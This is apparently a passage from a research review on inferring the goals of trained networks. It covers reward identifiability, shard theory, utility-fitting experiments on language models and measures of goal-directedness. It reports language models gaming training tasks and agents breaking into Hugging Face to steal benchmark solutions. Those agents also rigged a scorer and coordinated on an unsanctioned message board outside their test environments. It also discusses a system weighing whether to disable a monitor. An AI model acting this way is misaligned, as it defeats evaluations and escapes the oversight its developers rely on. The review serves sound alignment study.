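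Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to record the exact form of every human bias. They offer qualitative support, pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes. They concede that complexity depends on the programming language, and that someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

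The objection is strongest when the learner infers the planner and the reward together. Fixing the planner in advance, say as optimal planning, rules out the reversed pair, but not the reward for whatever the system does or the goals that change on a particular date. The conjecture also rests on facts about people, such as the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay. A network might be closer to an unbiased planner than a person is, or further from one, so the argument about complexity doesn't automatically apply to networks.

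Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that makes no assumption about the planner. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy this learner follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions about how people plan or what they want, which observation alone cannot supply. One way to obtain part of this knowledge is to learn the planner separately from the reward, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical challenges when they tried this.

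### Computable utility functions and partly specified goals

The broadest precisely defined class contains every utility function that some program can compute. A neural network is a program, so any goal it contains is presumably in this class. Unlike Markov rewards, these utility functions can depend on whole histories, so the class includes the goal of a driver who wants to take the coast road once.

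For worst-case analysis, the class of computable rewards is no better than the class of all rewards. A program can use the network's own code to compute the trivial reward, and a few more lines can make that reward change on any chosen date. The observer can weight programs by their length, but this brings back the difficulties with simplicity. The weights also cannot be calculated exactly, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every function.

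Instead of listing complete utility functions, the observer can make a weaker claim about the goal that many utility functions satisfy. For example, the observer might claim that the system would lose at least 5 units of utility by disabling the monitor and gain at most 3. A competent planner whose goal satisfies this claim leaves the monitor on, whatever else it wants. This makes it easier for the candidate class to include the system's true goal, because the observer has to be right about only two numbers rather than everything the system wants.

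Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism takes a similar approach to environments too complex for an agent to describe in full. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. The real environment only needs to satisfy the hypothesis, which can leave parts of the environment unspecified.

In the monitor example, the 5 might come from experiments in which the system gave up other things to keep the monitor running. The 3 is a bound on the residual, which covers every part of the goal that the observer has not specified. The system's behaviour when it had little to gain from disabling the monitor is no evidence for this bound.

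### Is there a goal to write down?

All these classes presuppose that the system has a goal, and researchers disagree about whether trained networks do.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They cite TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm. Someone could in principle read out such a network's objective and write it down. They expect the network to keep pursuing that objective in new situations, because it computes its behaviour from the objective each time.

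Their claim applies only to networks that are optimizers in this sense, and many trained networks, including ordinary image classifiers, are not. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. In a footnote, they assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives. They find this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

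Quintin Pope and Alex Turner offer a different picture in shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their proposal that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate. When a friend's smile activates someone's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend, and this creates an influence that favours friendship in similar contexts. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to reinforcement learners in general. In a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, Pope discusses whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless, coherent optimisation of a utility function or more like a mishmash of context-dependent desires.

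Turner makes the related claim that we should not expect reward to become what a trained agent wants. Reward changes the network's internal computations during training, much as a chisel shapes wood, and the resulting network need not contain any representation of reward. If he is right, there is no special reason to include the training reward in the class.

Critics reply that different influences at different times can add up to coherent behaviour, especially if one of them is a habit of checking for waste and inconsistency. They also argue that almost any policy, even a perfect utility maximiser's, can be divided into fragments that apply in different contexts, so such fragments are not evidence against a single goal. Others object that a network may learn an internal algorithm that pursues reward, even when the training method involves no planning. Some accept shards as a description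 of an early stage but ask how a more unified agent might emerge from them.

The argument has continued as language models have begun to game their training tasks, scoring well in ways their designers did not intend. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues against taking such behaviour as evidence that models want reward, because different motivations can produce identical behaviour and nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took a particular action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may want the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research, by contrast, sees early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both call for finer distinctions between motives than can be drawn from behaviour in training.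 Højmark and colleagues try to test for reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs.

For the observer, the dispute is partly about the size of the class. Suppose a delivery robot can deliver a parcel or recharge. At the depot, the charger is out of sight but no further away than the parcel's address, and the robot always delivers. In the street, the charger is in view, and the robot always recharges, even if the charger is ten steps further away than the address. No positive weights on the two outcomes fit both choices. A suitable pair of weights exists if the observer splits recharging into two features, "recharging at a charger seen from the street" and "recharging at any other". A weighted sum can therefore represent context-dependent desires, provided that the features include the contexts.

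But a reward on contexts also predicts that a planner willing to travel ten extra steps for a charger it can see will accept a route from the depot that is five steps longer overall, if that route leads through the street and on to the charger. A robot whose dispositions only respond to what is in front of it will ignore the detour. If the robot ignores the detour, the enlarged list of features fails too, and the observer has to add more features or fall back on a reward that restates the policy. If it takes the detour, it is planning around its own contexts, as the critics of shard theory expect capable systems to do.

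## Experiments that fit goals to trained neural networks

To find out whether a trained network has a goal, researchers can choose a class of candidate goals, fit it to part of the network's behaviour and check the fitted goal's predictions on the rest. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on the agent that learned to run to the right in a coin-collecting game. They knew the training reward and considered two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When they moved the coin away from the end, the agent often ran past it.

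Nobody has such a short list of candidate goals for a language model. Later studies therefore assume a broader class of goals, usually represented by a separate number for each outcome or a weighted sum of the network's internal features.

### Utilities over 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The outcomes came from a set of 500, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times, and presented the options in both orders.

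They assumed that each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the probability is 1/2.

This class allows any ranking of the outcomes, but it excludes most patterns of choice. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so there are 2^124,750 ways to pick a winner in every pair, and only about 2^3,767 of them agree with some ranking. If a model picked each winner at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as the models grew. These results are good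 evidence of a consistent ordering, because the class could easily have failed to fit.

In another test, closer to inverse reinforcement learning, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small decision problems, each with two starting states and two final states, and checked whether a reward on the final states could explain a model's utilities for the starting states. The fit improved with model size. It was much worse when they used implausible transition probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the method does not automatically produce a good fit.

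No one knows the true goals of these models, if they have any, so the researchers compared the fitted utilities with another kind of behaviour, the models' answers to open-ended questions such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Something other than the fitted utilities presumably determined most of the remaining answers.

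They also trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, so they knew the target. The model's agreement with the assembly on 2,550 held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But its open-ended answers matched the option with its own highest utility only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training. A utility function can therefore predict a model's forced choices well but its open-ended answers poorly.

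### Changing the answer options

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. A difference of 2.3a thus becomes a ratio of ten to one, and an error of that size in the fit would do the same.

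In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the same 11 countries using rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint in every comparison. The researchers averaged the ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so their experiment is not an exact replication.

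GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because it is indifferent or because it has learned to tell people that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Forced choices can suggest a preference where there is none, because the model has to pick something. In pairs where the models showed no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of the options' order. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their held-out predictions. Averaging removes a bias towards one letter, but not a slight tendency to favour one country's name. Neither experiment had GPT-4o allocate actual help, so they don't show which set of answers better predicts what it would do.

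The two groups also reached different conclusions about stability, partly because they varied different things. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes, but the model always had to choose between two options. Khan and colleagues changed how five models could answer 180 opinion questions, for instance by reversing the response options. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task with 600 pairs of cover letters, asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

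So a preference can stay the same when the question is reworded but change with the answer format. A class of utilities over outcomes then lacks a feature, in the sense used for feature-based learners. An observer could fit a separate utility function for each format, but would not know which one applies when the model is booking flights or editing code.

### Recovering a reward the experimenters knew

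Two studies of inverse reinforcement learning avoid part of this difficulty by training a network on a known reward before trying to infer it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Their class contained rewards of the form

R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b,

where h(o) is the original model's internal representation of a text o. They kept h fixed and chose w and b to score non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original one.

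To test the inferred reward, they used it to classify 500 held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic. They also trained new models with it and measured how likely those models were to produce toxic text when given prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of inferred reward | Toxicity probability before training | After training on the known reward | After training on the inferred reward |
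|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 84.15% | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million | 88.52% | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The method can therefore detect when training has failed to produce the intended behaviour.

The high accuracies are weaker evidence that the method recovered the reward. Both inferred rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the toxicity classifier that supplied the true reward. A perfect copy would have repeated the classifier's mistakes, so the test measures how well a reward detects toxicity rather than how closely it matches the true reward. Accuracy was also higher for the larger model, even though training hardly changed its probability of producing toxic text (its average toxicity score did fall, from 0.255 to 0.219). Some of the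 accuracy may therefore come from the model's representations and the labelled examples rather than from any goal the network acquired in training.

The reward was only partially identifiable here too. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others mainly gave non-toxic text large rewards. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but an auditor who wants to know what an existing network will do cannot choose a reward this way.

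*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, therefore infers a probability distribution over rewards, which are again weighted sums of fixed internal features. The data are pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from a model trained on a known reward and one from the original model. The inferred reward should score the trained model's text higher. For toxicity, it did so in 75.2 per cent of pairs with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3 per cent with an eight-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

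Even the true reward would probably miss some pairs, because both models generate text partly at random and the trained model's text is sometimes worse. The fair comparison is therefore with the true reward's score on the same pairs. An auditor who did not know the true reward could not make this comparison, and could not tell how many misses were due to chance and how many to something missing from the class.

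### A warning that cannot sound

Bou and colleagues add the data in five rounds and treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that ambiguity is falling. If the distribution widened, they say, this would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. In their model, however, it cannot widen. They give each weight its own normal distribution, and at the best fit its variance s² satisfies

1/s²(new) = 1/s²(old) + α² Σ over pairs E[ q(1 − q) ] (Δφ)².

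Here q is the predicted probability that the first text wins, Δφ is the difference between the two texts in the feature that the weight multiplies, and α is a fixed constant. No term in the sum is negative, so the variance cannot grow unless the optimisation is incomplete, even if every new pair contradicts the earlier ones. A learner with the wrong reward class would therefore also show the narrowing that Bou and colleagues observed, just as the Bayesian learner became almost certain that a driver did not value comfort.

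Their uncertainty measure is more useful for detecting unusual text. The variance of the inferred reward for a text is

Var R(o) = Σ over i of sᵢ² φᵢ(o)²,

and they standardise the features to have an average of zero in the training data. The variance therefore grows as a text moves away from that average, which largely explains the correlation of 0.989 they found between the two. In a test with irrelevant keywords inserted into prompts, this variance distinguished the altered cases with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58. But a text can have ordinary values on every feature in the class and still differ in something the network responds to, and the variance gives no warning of that.

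### What a poor fit can show

A low score can mean that the network behaves randomly, that its goal is outside the class, or that it has no goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score that helps to separate these cases. For a given utility function U, they find the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of expected utility. The system's goal-directedness is how much better the best of these policies predicts its actions than random guessing does:

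MEG(U) = max over p of E[ Σ over decisions ( log p(action) − log(1/number of actions) ) ].

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each with probability 1/2, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing has an average log-probability of −0.69, and the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse has −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the score measures how well the cheese explains the mouse's movements and not whether the mouse likes cheese.

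When the utility function is unknown, the observer takes the highest score achieved by any utility function in a chosen class. Suppose another mouse always runs left. If the class contains only utilities for getting the cheese, the best prediction is a coin toss and the mouse scores 0. Adding a utility for being on the left raises the score to 0.69. A score of 0 therefore shows that no goal in the class explains the mouse's behaviour, but the mouse may still have a goal outside the class. Adding candidates never lowers the score, and if the class includes a utility for whatever the system does, every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

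The two mice fall short of the maximum for different reasons. The average log loss of a prediction p splits into two parts,

−E[log p] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ p),

where H(π) is the randomness of the system's own policy and KL(π ‖ p) is the additional loss from predicting it wrongly. For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the whole loss of 0.50 is randomness, so no other class could predict it better. For the mouse that always runs left, the whole loss of 0.69 comes from the wrong class. An observer can tell them apart by running each mouse repeatedly from the same starting position with the cheese on the same side.

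*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between language model errors that come from consistent deviation (bias) and those that come from variation between runs (variance). It measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance and calls this share error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 and a model that alternates between 8 and 12 both have a mean squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

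Across all the tasks and frontier models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, so they think scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. This limits how much of the behaviour in long tasks any fixed goal can explain, unless the behaviour model allows for a lot of noise. A precaution that is safe under every candidate goal also protects an observer less, because a random mistake may cause harm that could not be predicted from any goal.

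Incoherence does not directly measure whether a model has a goal. Hägele and colleagues measure error against the outcome the task calls for, so a model that consistently lacks a fact can have as much bias as one that consistently pursues a different goal. Conversely, a model might competently pursue a different goal in each run. Its results would vary greatly between runs, but an observer who examined each run separately could find a goal in every one.

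### From held-out choices to untested situations

A good held-out score supports a narrower conclusion than realizability. Suppose that the fitted goal wrongly predicts a fraction e of choices in situations like those tested. With n independent held-out choices, the measured error rate is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of e with probability at least 1 − δ. For the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to match the citizens' assembly, n is 2,550 and the measured error rate is 9.4 per cent. If the questions are an independent random sample, e is at most about 12.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

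Suppose the model encounters a new mix of situations, each at most B times as common as it was in the tests. Its error rate on the new mix is then at most Be, where e is its error rate in the tests. This bound is about 60 per cent when B = 5, and it is useless when B is above 8.3 because it exceeds 100 per cent. If the new mix includes a kind of situation that never occurred in the tests, no finite B exists. More test questions of the old kind would make the estimate of e more precise but would not change this.

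Accuracy also does not measure the size of each mistake or the margin of each correct prediction. If the fitted utilities of two outcomes are 1 and 0, the prediction is correct whether the true utilities are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.99. In the second case, a small change in circumstances could reverse the choice. Held-out accuracy therefore does not provide the bound on residuals needed to guarantee that a plan is safe.

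Khan and colleagues show that prediction from one topic to another can fail. They had language models answer a cultural survey on behalf of 65 countries, then grouped the countries using only some of the survey's six dimensions. When they used few dimensions, the groups matched those from the full survey barely better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

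Optimising a fitted reward can also create new situations. When Bou and colleagues trained a language model on the reward inferred from the first round of data, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which had little toxicity but made no sense. Training on the rewards from later rounds avoided this and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the known reward. In a separate comparison, a single-round fit predicted 76.0 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and the five-round fit predicted 75.2 per cent. If the first-round reward resembled that single-round fit, its held-out accuracy would not have revealed the failure.

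Training a model on an inferred reward is therefore a stronger test than predicting more pairs, since optimisation pushes the model towards texts that the reward overrates. The test still covers only one kind of task, and a reward that reproduces polite continuations of internet text might capture none of the goals that guide the same network when it controls a computer.

### Motives without a list of candidates

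Investigators of a real incident usually have no reward class fixed in advance. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said at the time that they did so to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, The Decoder reported. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed in August. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour.

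The contractor's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), has a different emphasis. It reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark, and that they then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own test environment, used an unsanctioned message board during the period under investigation.

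The two accounts suggest different precautions. Hiding the solutions more securely might stop agents that want the solutions, but it would not stop agents that want a favourable score and already have another way to cheat. A favourable score may itself be a means to something else. The same ambiguity divides researchers over whether models want reward.

Investigators who start from the record can find motives that nobody would have put on a list, but they cannot use the same record as an independent test of those motives. METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents and investigate which motives drove the most serious ones, and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives. Investigators could then write down rival explanations and test them on fresh runs, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. For example, investigators could rerun the agents in a sealed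 simulation with a scorer that accepts the first cheat. Agents whose only goal was a favourable score would have no reason to continue, while agents whose goal was to find the solutions would keep looking for them.
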